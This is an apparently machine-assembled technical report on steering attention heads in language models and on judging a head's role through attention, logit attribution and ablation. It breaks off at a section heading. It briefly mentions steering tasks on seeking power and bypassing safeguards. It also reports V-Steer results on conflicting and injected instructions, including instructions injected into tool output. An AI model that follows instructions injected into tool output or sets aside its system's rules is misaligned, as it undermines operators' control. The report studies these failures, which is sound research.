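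The main drawback is slower generation. With 100,000 tokens of input, Qwen3-8B generated 3.6 tokens per second instead of 6.1. Peak memory did not rise, and total computation rose by only a few per cent because processing such a long prompt takes far more computation than generating the answer.

DySCO complicates the case for steering only a few heads, because it boosts all of them without breaking the output. This is probably because the boost is small. Ye and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 or 2.5, while PASTA's $\alpha$ of 0.01 is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 100, and the boost to the gaze heads was practically unlimited. Text with 10% of a head's attention goes to 22% under DySCO and to 92% under PASTA. DySCO's gains also shrank with a stronger boost, with MRCR falling from 19.6 to 18.1 as $\beta$ rose from 2.5 to 3.5. The experiments vary which heads DySCO reads but always boost every head,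 so they don't show whether boosting only the 16 retrieval heads would work as well or allow a stronger boost.

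## The case for steering every head, or for editing keys and values

DySCO, which doubles the weight of chosen tokens in every head, is one of several methods that need no list of heads to steer. Their designers argue that making such a list takes too much work and that mild steering barely affects the heads that don't need it. Other researchers edit the keys or values rather than the attention weights themselves, mainly for speed. Most of them still choose which heads to edit.

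### SpotLight

With SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor introduced in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), a user marks some instructions and sets a target share of attention for them. In every head, at every step, the software measures the share $\psi$ that the marked tokens already get. If this is below the target $\psi^*$, it adds the same bias to the score of each marked token:

$$B = \ln\frac{\psi^*}{\psi}$$

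Suppose a head gives the instructions 10% of its attention and the target is 30%. The bias is $\ln 3$, which triples the weight of the marked tokens from 0.10 to 0.30. The other tokens still have 0.90, so the total is 1.20, and after rescaling the instructions have $0.30/1.20 = 25\%$. In general,

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi^*}{1 + \psi^* - \psi}$$

The new share therefore falls short of the target in every head that started below it. The shortfall is small at the 10% target that Venkateswaran and Contractor used in their main experiments, where even a head that had put almost no attention on the instructions ends up at about 9%.

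SpotLight and PASTA were tested on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters using IFEval, whose instructions a program can check. The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points with SpotLight and 0.9 with PASTA. When the two supporting facts in each HotpotQA prompt were marked, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points with SpotLight and 1.3 with PASTA.

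Venkateswaran and Contractor also steered smaller parts of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering one head, or all the heads in one layer, often did worse than no steering. Steering the head with the same number in every layer helped, and steering every head helped most. They conclude that information about instructions is spread across the model. But head numbers are arbitrary, so steering the same-numbered head in each of the 32 layers amounts to steering 32 unrelated heads. None of these experiments tested a well-chosen set of 50 heads.

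### InstABoost

InstABoost, the method in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, is simpler. It adds one constant $B$ to the scores of the instruction tokens in every head and layer:

$$s'_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_{ij} + B & \text{if } j \text{ is an instruction token} \\ s_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This multiplies the weight of each instruction token, relative to other tokens, by $M = e^B$. The experiments tune $M$ between 1 and 20, so $B$ is at most 3.0.

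The argument against choosing heads is that if a head pays little attention to the instruction, multiplying that attention by a small factor barely changes it, so there is no need to find and exclude such heads. The table shows the instruction's final share of a head's attention for each starting share.

| Method | From 0.1% | From 1% | From 10% | From 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstABoost, $M = 5$ | 0.5% | 4.8% | 36% | 68% |
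| InstABoost, $M = 20$ | 2.0% | 17% | 69% | 90% |
| PASTA's strength, $M = 100$ | 9.1% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| SpotLight, target 10% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 10% | 30% |
| SpotLight, target 30% | 23% | 23% | 25% | 30% |

The argument holds at $M = 5$, but at $M = 20$ a head that started with 1% of its attention on the instruction ends with 17%, which is no longer a slight change. The argument also doesn't cover heads that already give the instruction a moderate share of attention for some other purpose. InstABoost changes these heads the most, whereas SpotLight makes its largest changes in heads that ignored the instruction.

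The same work predicts that too much boosting will drown useful context. The prediction comes from Logicbreaks, a simplified model of a transformer in which pieces of text act as if-then rules and the rules that currently apply share the attention equally. With $m$ instruction rules and $k$ other rules, each of the others gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m e^B + k}$$

With two instruction rules, six others and $M = 5$, the denominator rises from 8 to 16, so a rule that works against the instruction needs about twice the strength to succeed. But a harmless detail from the user's question also loses half its weight, and in Logicbreaks a fact takes effect only if its weight passes a threshold. The protection and the damage come from the same factor, so raising $B$ always increases both. In a small model trained on logic problems, accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to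 99.3% as $B$ rose to 2.5.

Venkateswaran and Contractor's formula shows that SpotLight raises the instruction's share of a head's attention no higher than the target. At a target of 30%, SpotLight leaves most of the head's attention on other text, while InstABoost at $M = 20$ can leave less than a third. The proof offered for the claim that SpotLight is more likely to take too much attention from the context, because its bias grows as the instruction's share shrinks, assumes instead that it raises the share to at least the target. SpotLight may cause problems for a different reason, which is that it pulls attention to the instruction in heads that normally do something else.

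There is some evidence that strong steering can keep a model from answering the question. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was told to sound sad and asked to define art, it gave a sad definition with a SpotLight target of 20%, but only described its sadness with a target of 40%. With InstABoost, it still answered the question at $M = 19$.

The full comparison covers 15 tasks on this model. The table gives average success rates in per cent and leaves out two tasks on bypassing safeguards.

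| Method | Expressing an emotion (6 tasks) | Seeking power or wealth (4) | Avoiding toxic text (1) | Factual questions (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 59.0 |
| Instruction, no steering | 69.3 | 86.0 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| PASTA | 82.3 | 88.5 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| SpotLight | 92.7 | 79.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 88.0 | 92.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |

InstABoost is the most consistent of the three methods. It improves on the plain instruction where there is room to improve and loses almost nothing elsewhere. SpotLight matched or beat it on all six emotions, but its text was less fluent. On the emotion tasks, where another model scored fluency from 0 to 2, SpotLight averaged 1.42, InstABoost 1.74 and PASTA 1.81.

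The comparison is a weak test of whether to steer only selected heads. InstABoost and SpotLight used a strength tuned for each task, while PASTA used its usual strength throughout. PASTA's heads also came from a very loose rule, which accepted any head that ranked in the top 700 of 1,024 on every task. PASTA may have lost because of its strength or its poor choice of heads, rather than because it steered only some of them.

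### Changing where heads look by editing keys

Editing the keys of marked tokens can redirect a head before it computes any weights. Li and colleagues do this with a method called SEKA. In its basic form, the new key for a marked token is

$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

The matrix $P$ extracts the part of the key that lies along certain directions. The edit multiplies that part by $1 + g$, where $g$ sets the strength, and leaves the rest unchanged. The full method adds a second term of the same form, with its own directions and strength, and halves the sum of the two terms.

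The edit is equivalent to adding $g\, q_i^{\top} P k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ to the attention score. Unlike InstABoost's constant, this amount depends on the query, so SEKA raises the score of a key that already matches the query and can further lower the score of one that doesn't. In the toy head from the start of this report, the key for "Ruiz" is $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ and its score is 3. If $P$ keeps the first entry and $g$ is 0.5, the key becomes $(4.5, 0, 0, 0)$, the score rises to 4.5, and the attention weight rises from 0.81 to 0.95. If the first entry of the query were $-2$ instead of 2, the same edit would lower the score from $-3$ to $-4.5$.

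To find the directions, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences with questions, such as one about a portfolio manager who allocates capital. They recorded the keys of the answer, "capital", after a relevant question, after an irrelevant one, and with no question. The question has to come first because a token's key can reflect only what precedes it. $P$ keeps the directions along which the keys with a relevant question and those with no question vary together most strongly. SEKA then edits only the key-value heads that are sensitive enough to the question's relevance.

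On CounterFact, where a new fact replaces an old one, SEKA raised Qwen3-4B's score from 45.0 to 99.0, compared with 97.2 for PASTA. Putting asterisks around the new fact raised it only to 57.7. For some instructions, though, asterisks worked as well as SEKA. When asked to rewrite pronouns, Qwen3-14B scored 98.7 with asterisks and 98.5 with SEKA.

Li and colleagues also replaced the learned directions with random ones, first in the chosen heads and then in all of them.

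| Test and model | No steering | SEKA | Random directions, chosen heads | Random directions, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, Qwen3-4B | 90.5 | 93.3 | 88.7 | 37.0 |
| Pronouns, Qwen3-8B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 80.9 |
| Pronouns, Gemma3-4B | 35.3 | 81.1 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| CounterFact, Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 95.3 |

They take the collapse in the first row as conclusive evidence that selecting heads is essential. But in the last two rows, editing every head did better than editing the chosen ones. They also never applied the learned directions to all heads, so the experiment can't show that SEKA itself needs the selection.

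The number of heads edited mattered in a separate test where one of 30 passages contained the answer. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Editing the middle passages in 41 to 48 of Qwen3-8B's 288 key-value heads roughly evened out accuracy across positions, with little loss at either end.

### Contextual heads and focus directions

SEKA needs someone to mark the important text. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement. They first looked for what they call contextual heads, which give the most attention to the relevant document when a model answers a question from 20 documents, only one of them relevant. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 37 of the 672 heads gave the relevant document more than 10% of their attention on average.

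Only five of the top 20 contextual heads are also among the top 20 retrieval heads. The two scores measure different things, since a contextual head can spread its attention over the whole document instead of picking out the token to copy. Both groups are small, but a list of heads chosen by one score is a poor substitute for a list chosen by the other.

Zhu and colleagues then told the software which document was relevant and raised its share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ gives a larger increase. At $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 10% becomes 79%. Doing this in the top 20 contextual heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model reached when the prompt contained no irrelevant documents. Reducing attention to the relevant document in the same 20 heads cut accuracy to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without that document. A weaker increase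 in up to 20 random heads changed accuracy by less than 0.3%.

To replace the label, they trained two vectors for each head, $d_Q$ and $d_K$, and added them to all of that head's queries and keys:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(Q + \alpha d_Q)(K + \alpha d_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

These are the focus directions. Multiplying out the product for one query and one key gives

$$q_i \cdot k_j + \alpha\, d_Q \cdot k_j + \left(\alpha\, q_i \cdot d_K + \alpha^2\, d_Q \cdot d_K\right)$$

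The terms in brackets are the same for every token $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. In this formula, only the query vector changes the attention weights. The key vector could also change them if the software adds it before rotary position encoding, because its effect would then depend on the distance between tokens.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ in the top 20 contextual heads, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, a much smaller gain than with the label. The extra attention came mostly from the first tokens of the prompt, and attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall. This may be due to the training prompts, which contained only the relevant document. The vectors could therefore learn to favour documents over default tokens, but not to distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

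The gains hardly carried over to HELMET, the long-context benchmark. At 32,000 tokens, the best of four settings raised the same model's average from 54.30 to 54.58, and at 64,000 tokens, all four settings lowered the average.

### V-Steer

Zeng and colleagues edit values instead. Their method, V-Steer, multiplies the cached values of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's conflicting instruction by 0.25. With $m_j$ for the factor applied to token $j$, the head's weighted sum becomes

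$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(m_j v_j)$$

Each factor appears in only one term, so changing $m_j$ changes only token $j$'s contribution to this head's output. Attention weights can't be changed independently in this way, because a head's weights must sum to 1 and raising one lowers the rest.

The rows below show the difference in the toy head. The first is the original head, the second doubles the value of "Ruiz", and the third doubles the attention weight on "Ruiz" relative to the other tokens.

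| | Added to logit by "Ruiz" | By "met" | By both "Ana"s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.24 | 0.11 | −0.08 | 3.27 |
| Value doubled | 6.48 | 0.11 | −0.08 | 6.51 |
| Relative weight doubled | 3.58 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 3.60 |

The value edit is also much stronger here, because "Ruiz" already had 81% of the attention and its weight could not rise much further. Values have no such limit, so large factors can make a head write a larger vector than it ever does in normal use. The independence holds only inside the edited head, because later layers read the changed residual stream and their queries, keys and attention can all shift.

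V-Steer uses direct logit attribution to pick heads anew for each prompt, but its selection can be far from sparse. It has to edit heads that share values as a group, and it selects the whole group if the user's instruction contributes more than the system's in any one of those heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, where each group has four heads, V-Steer would edit 68% of the groups if a quarter of the heads met this condition independently.

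On simple conflicts, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 6.8% of the time without steering and 83.5% with V-Steer. On IHEval, a broader set of conflicts, V-Steer raised its average score from 11.4 to 38.3, but its score on the IHEval cases with instructions injected into tool output stayed at zero.

A cruder version boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, so nobody has to mark the conflicting phrases. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 66.1 to 57.6, which is unsurprising because the user's message contains the question. Multiplying the user's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 raised the score to 64.2, and the model still followed the system message in 60.6% of simple conflicts.

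### Speed and memory

Methods that change attention weights usually lose the speed of programs such as FlashAttention and repeat the change for every new token. SEKA changes the keys before such a program runs. V-Steer changes the stored values once, after the model has read the prompt. It needs the attention weights only at that point, to choose heads.

The table compares each method with the same model without steering. Hardware and prompts differ between studies, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

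| Study | Method | What it changes | Time without and with steering | Peak memory without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkateswaran and Contractor | SpotLight | attention scores | 3.70 s, 4.91 s | – |
| Li and colleagues | PASTA | attention weights | 0.55 s, 1.58 s | 27.6 GB, 50.8 GB |
| Li and colleagues | SEKA | keys | 0.55 s, 0.58 s | 27.6 GB, 27.7 GB |
| Zeng and colleagues | Attention reweighting | attention weights | 10.3 ms, 24.7 ms per token | 15.4 GB, 15.5 GB |
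| Zeng and colleagues | V-Steer | values | 10.3 ms, 10.4 ms per token | 15.4 GB, 15.5 GB |

Editing keys or values adds almost no time, while changing attention takes up to three times as long. The memory results look contradictory, possibly because Li and colleagues ran ten prompts at once, averaging over 4,000 tokens each, and a full table of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length. SpotLight's slowdown ranged from 3% to 33%, depending on the task and model.

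### Strength or selection?

Some experiments that steered every head broke the model, and others improved it. The most obvious possible explanation is that they differed in steering strength. PASTA's factor of 0.01 has the same effect as adding $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, to the scores of the marked tokens. The table lists experiments that changed attention in all or nearly all heads, ordered from the weakest change to the strongest.

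| Experiment | Heads steered | Equivalent $B$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DySCO | all | 0.7 to 0.9 | modest gains on long texts |
| InstABoost | all | up to 3.0 | gains on most instructions |
| Contextual heads, $\tau = 0.1$ | 600 of 672 | 3.5 from a 10% share, 5.1 from 1% | accuracy below the unsteered model |
| PASTA on JSON formatting | all | 4.6 | worse than no steering |
| Control for gaze heads | all | practically unlimited | unusable output |

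The outcomes correlate with steering strength, although the models and tasks differ. SpotLight also needs a $B$ of 4.6 to reach a 10% target in a head that gives the instructions 0.1% of its attention. It still works, presumably because it never takes more than a tenth of a head's attention for the instructions. The damage therefore seems to depend on how much attention the rest of the text loses, summed over all the heads.

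But steering strength doesn't explain everything. The most direct test comes from Zhu and colleagues, who varied both the number of heads and the strength in one model. They report that accuracy fell below the unsteered model only at the strongest setting, which is consistent with the strength explanation. Yet at milder settings, accuracy also declined when they steered more than the top 20 heads, so selecting heads still helped when steering was moderate.

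Zeng and colleagues' V-Steer comparison also favours selecting heads, though by less than their headline figure suggests. They tested four versions of the simple conflicts on Llama-3.1-8B and counted an output as collapsed if it kept repeating the same five-token phrase.

| Heads whose values V-Steer edits | Followed the system (average of four tests) | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by direct logit attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
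| All | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those not selected | 9.8% | 0.38% |

Editing all heads multiplied the collapse rate by 14, but fewer than three outputs in a thousand collapsed, and the model followed the system slightly more often. The last row is better evidence that the selection picks out a real difference between heads. Editing the heads in that row barely improved obedience and caused at least as many collapses as editing every head. The strength of the edits can't explain this, because the factors were the same in every row.

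The right choice may depend on the task. An instruction about tone or format has to influence every word of an answer, and steering all heads gently does this well without a search for the right ones. Finding one fact among many documents may require steering fewer heads more strongly. When Venkateswaran and Contractor marked the relevant facts and gently steered every head of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy rose from 54% to 59%. When Zhu and colleagues marked the relevant document and strongly steered 20 well-chosen heads of a smaller model, its accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The two tests used different questions, but the gap is large enough to make selecting heads worth the effort for retrieval.

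## Does where a head looks show what it contributes?

Most of the methods so far choose heads by their attention, though V-Steer uses direct logit attribution. The retrieval score, the gaze score and the measure behind contextual heads all record whether a head attends to the right text or image at the right moment. But attention weights don't show what a head writes, so a head that attends strongly to the answer could contribute far less than one that attends to it only slightly.

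### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about this question before anyone had named retrieval heads. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small models, most of which sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Each model had a recurrent network, which gives every word a vector influenced by the words around it, followed by a single layer of attention. Researchers commonly displayed the attention weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the classification.

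The first test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to the word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity averaged only 0.37. The second test changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. It gave the same probability with very different weights that emphasized "was".

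The arithmetic of these classifiers shows how that can happen. Write $\alpha_t$ for the weight on word $t$, $h_t$ for its vector, $\theta$ for the final layer and $\sigma$ for the function that turns a score into a probability. Then

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

Each word contributes its attention weight multiplied by $\theta \cdot h_t$. If the recurrent network has spread the review's negative tone across all the vectors, $\theta \cdot h_t$ may be about −4.6 for both "waste" and "was". Moving attention from one to the other then leaves the probability at 1%. Jain and Wallace suspected such mixing, and in a simpler model that kept the word vectors separate, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

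Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the altered weights proved little. Jain and Wallace had searched for them one text at a time and bypassed the part of the model that computes attention, so a trained model might never produce them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. On two news datasets, equal weights on every word worked almost as well as learned ones (an F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one), so those datasets could not show much about attention.

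They then trained complete models to match the originals' predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less than when they searched one text at a time. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave both to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the altered ones and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original attention had evidently picked out useful words. But on a similar task about anaemia, the altered weights did just as well as the originals.

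Neither paper establishes whether where a single head attends in a language model shows what it contributes. In these classifiers, all information about the text passes through one set of attention weights, and the dispute was over which word determined the output. A language model has hundreds of heads, each adding to a residual stream that would continue without it, so a head may attend strongly to a passage without affecting the answer. In both kinds of model, though, the vector at a token can contain information from other tokens. For example, the vectors at "Semper Opera House" can contain information from "Yuki".

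Attention can also be uninformative in language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where most of the failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it obeyed. The words "Do not" got 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so the attention of a few heads could still have differed.

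### A head that lowers the word it attends to

The clearest case of attention misleading an observer comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed one of them, head 7 in layer 10. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because words that have appeared once often appear again. The head then attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

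Part of the evidence comes from calculations on the head's matrices. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attended only to that token, the token's own logit would be among the ten that fell most. When the model is predicting a given token, the key that best matches the head's query is that token's own key for 95.7% of the vocabulary. The head therefore attends to the token the model is predicting and lowers its logit.

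These calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on ordinary web text. They removed everything the head did except lowering the logits of attended tokens that the model was already predicting. This reduced version kept 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

A head that suppresses the token it attends to could still get a high retrieval score. While a model copies a needle, earlier layers predict the needle's next token, and a suppressing head would attend to that token. If other heads raise the token's logit by more than this head lowers it, the model writes the token anyway, and the suppressing head's retrieval score rises along with the scores of the heads that did the copying. Similarly, when GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with one of two names, suppressing heads lower the logit of the right name, but not by enough to change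 the model's answer. Steering a suppressing head toward a passage would make the model less likely to repeat that passage.

### Scoring heads by what they write

Gema and colleagues propose a score that includes the size and sign of what a head writes. They call it Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS. It builds on direct logit attribution, in which source token $j$ contributes its attention weight times the effect of its written value on the logit of the answer token $y$:

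$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O\, v_j$$

They illustrate the formula with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". The first gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30, but its output there has no component in the direction of "Yuki", so $\phi_j$ is about zero. The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". A method that selects heads by attention weight would choose the first head. Steering that head wouldn't help either, because even a weight of 1 would add nothing to the logit of "Yuki".

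A head may also raise the answer's logit from everywhere in the text, perhaps because the answer is a common word. LOCOS therefore subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$,

$$\text{LOCOS} = \text{average of} \left( \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j \right)$$

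where the average is over all the correct answer tokens the model writes in trials it gets mostly right. In an example with invented numbers, a needle of 12 tokens adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. Twelve average tokens from the rest of the text would add 0.23, so the head scores 4.47 at that step.

If a head wrote equally strongly toward the answer from every token, $\phi_j$ would be proportional to the attention weight, and LOCOS would rank the head's reading of the needle as an attention score does. The original retrieval score is also a reasonable approximation for heads that copy the token they attend to, but it fails when the answer is not a copy of that token. The highest average score for any head was 0.97 on literal needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa.

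### Removing the heads that LOCOS finds

Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of six models (three from the Qwen3 family, two from Gemma 3, and OLMo-3.1-32B) using one-hop NoLiMa questions in texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then ablated the top-ranked heads and tested the models on 800 other trials. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is roughly the share of the reference answer that appears in order in the model's output. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with no heads ablated.

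| Heads ablated | Chosen by LOCOS | By the original score on needle tests | By the original score on NoLiMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In five of the six models, ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought the score to nearly zero, and in Qwen3-32B it fell to 0.077.

A score of zero could mean that the model had stopped producing sensible text. To check, the group gave the ablated models questions that don't require retrieval: which country a city is in, 100 popular general-knowledge questions, and simple sums. Accuracy stayed near normal. Ablating the same heads did lower scores on literal needle tests in five of the six models, though less than on NoLiMa, so LOCOS finds heads that serve both kinds of retrieval.

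Another objection is that the result is circular, since removing heads that raise the answer's logit is bound to lower it. In reply, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance barely changed. But a head can get a negative score much more easily by lowering the answer's logit from the needle, as a copy-suppressing head would. In the example with 3,000 tokens, a head that contributed nothing from the needle would have to add 249 to the answer's logit from the rest of the text to score −1, while a suppressing head would only have to subtract about 1 from within the needle. If many of the 50 heads suppress the answer, removing them should help the model, and this control doesn't answer the objection.

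Tests on other tasks are better evidence, because those tasks weren't used to choose the heads. Ablating 50 LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a long story. Ablating random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of 12 comparisons across six models and these two tasks.

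However, removing LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of the 12. On MuSiQue, removing heads chosen by the original score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo. Gema and colleagues suggest that such questions also need literal copying. On BABILong, by contrast, removing heads chosen by the original score slightly raised accuracy in three models.

### How much of the gain comes from writing?

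Unlike the original retrieval score, LOCOS includes what the head writes, and it compares the needle with the rest of the text instead of checking where the largest attention weight falls. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gema and colleagues built a version that makes the same comparison using only attention weights.

Ablating 50 heads chosen by the attention-only version lowered Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa score to 0.148, compared with 0.292 for the original scoring method and zero for LOCOS, so roughly half the improvement came from measuring attention better. In Qwen3-32B, what the heads write mattered more, with scores of 0.346 for the attention-only version and 0.077 for LOCOS. The two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version found the more important heads, since ablating 20 of them lowered the score to 0.118, compared with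 0.369 for LOCOS.

One possible reason for the Gemma result is that LOCOS, like any direct logit attribution, misses what later layers do with a head's output. Gema and colleagues tried a correction that estimates, layer by layer, how the rest of the network usually transforms the residual stream. The correction closed much of the gap when they ablated many heads, but the heads it ranked highest were less important than those plain LOCOS ranked highest. The missed effects therefore probably don't fully explain the result.

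Activation patching does count effects that pass through later layers. For two models, the group ran each prompt with its needle removed or scrambled, inserted one head's output from the intact run, and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to its strongest competitor's. Only two of the ten heads that patching ranked highest in Qwen3-8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the LOCOS top ten. The LOCOS heads matter as a group, but a high LOCOS score is weak evidence that any one of them matters alone. Patching every head takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS.

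### Pointing and writing in vision-language models

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, made the same distinction for models that read several images at once. They showed each model five or six photographs, separated by unrelated text, and asked which of four captions described the one containing, say, a zebra. All four captions mentioned zebras, so the model had to find the right photograph. They examined every head at the last mention of "zebra" and scored it in two ways:

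- A *pointer* head gives the right image more attention than any other image. The best one in each of four models did so in 87% to 92% of trials, against 18% for guessing.
- A *writer* head has an output from which the right image can be identified. For each head, they trained a small network to match its output to one of 1,200 images. The best heads allowed it to pick the right one 47% to 60% of the time.

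Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both scores, compared with about nine expected by chance. Among heads that pointed about equally well, the better ones had writer scores around four times as high as the worse ones.

Attention alone worked well for finding the relevant image. In a separate test with ten images and questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?", a single pointer head picked the right image 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the best of three dedicated image-search models. The models containing the pointer heads answered only 66% to 68% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, so information about where to look was often present when the answer was wrong.

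To see which heads the answers depend on, Park and colleagues set the outputs of chosen heads to zero from the mention of the first object ("sofa") to the end of the prompt. They preferred this to masking a head's query because a head with a masked query still produces output. The table shows the change in accuracy for one of their models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, in percentage points relative to removing the same number of random heads.

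| Images in the prompt | Heads removed | Pointers that also write | Pointers only | Writers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | −6.9 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 30 | −8.8 | −1.7 | +1.0 |

Removing the heads that were on both lists did the most damage at every setting in this model. It also did the most damage on average in the four main models when ten or more were removed. One exception was InternVL3.5-8B, where removing 25 or more pointer-only heads often did as much damage or more.

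The heads on both lists also tend to be better pointers, which gives them an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to what they write. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five of these heads that Park and colleagues removed rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. A fairer test would compare heads that point equally well and differ only in what they write.

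The outputs of writer-only heads contained enough information to identify the image, most of it taken directly from the image's own tokens, yet the model performed almost as well without them. A trained network can extract information from a head's output that the model itself never uses. LOCOS is stricter in this respect because it counts only output that pushes toward the answer.

### Deciding a disputed case

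Attention weights establish where a head reads, and the pointer heads show that this can be a good guide to which passage or image is relevant. If a token's weight is zero, $\phi_j$ is also zero, so the token contributes nothing through that head at that step. Its passage could still be the source of the answer, because earlier heads may have copied the passage's content to other tokens. A large weight can come with a positive, negative or zero contribution.

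The most direct way to test whether a head that attends to the right place also carries the answer is to keep its attention fixed and change only the values it reads. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did this with Pythia, a family of small language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the models prefer "John" to the correct "Mary" for a period early in training. Dahiya and Blondin had found a group of heads that contributed to this mistake. To test whether these heads were copying the name from its first mention, they replaced only the heads' values at that mention with values from a prompt that had the other name there. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name. The correct name gained between 0.21 and 0.97 logits on its nearest rival.

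In the toy head, the test would replace the value at "Ruiz" with the value at "Diaz" from the prompt "Ana Diaz met Ana", while keeping the attention weight at 0.81. If the head copies both surnames equally well, "Ruiz" loses 3.24 logits, "Diaz" gains 3.24, and the probability of "Ruiz" falls from 78% to about 0.5%. A suppressing head would move the logits the other way, and a head that only attends to the surname would leave both unchanged.

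The same test would also work for non-literal retrieval. Suppose a head attends to "Semper Opera House" and LOCOS indicates that it writes "Yuki". A second prompt could say that Lena lives next to the opera house. The landmark's tokens are identical in both prompts, so if swapping in the head's values at those tokens from the second prompt changes the answer to "Lena", the head must be carrying the name. Patching the head's whole output would be less clear evidence, because the head might also have been reading from a different place in the second prompt. In models with grouped-query attention, the software must apply the swap to one head alone and leave the shared cached value unchanged.

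A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The head may carry no information about the name, or other heads may supply the same name from the same passage and hide this head's contribution.

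## Does removing a head show what it was for?

Attention doesn't settle what a head contributes, so most claims about retrieval heads also rely on ablation. Someone removes a head, the model gets worse at a task, and they conclude that the head was doing that task. Five things have to be true for the conclusion to follow:

1. The software removed that head and nothing else.
2. The score reflects how well the model does the task.
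3. Removing other heads does less damage, and removing this head does less damage to other tasks.
4. The rest of the model works as it did before.
5. The head has no other function that explains the loss.

Removing an important head can leave a model's score unchanged if the score was already as low as it could go, or if other parts of the model made up for the loss. People who conclude that a head is unimportant because the model does just as well without it can therefore be wrong.

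### Zeroing the wrong numbers

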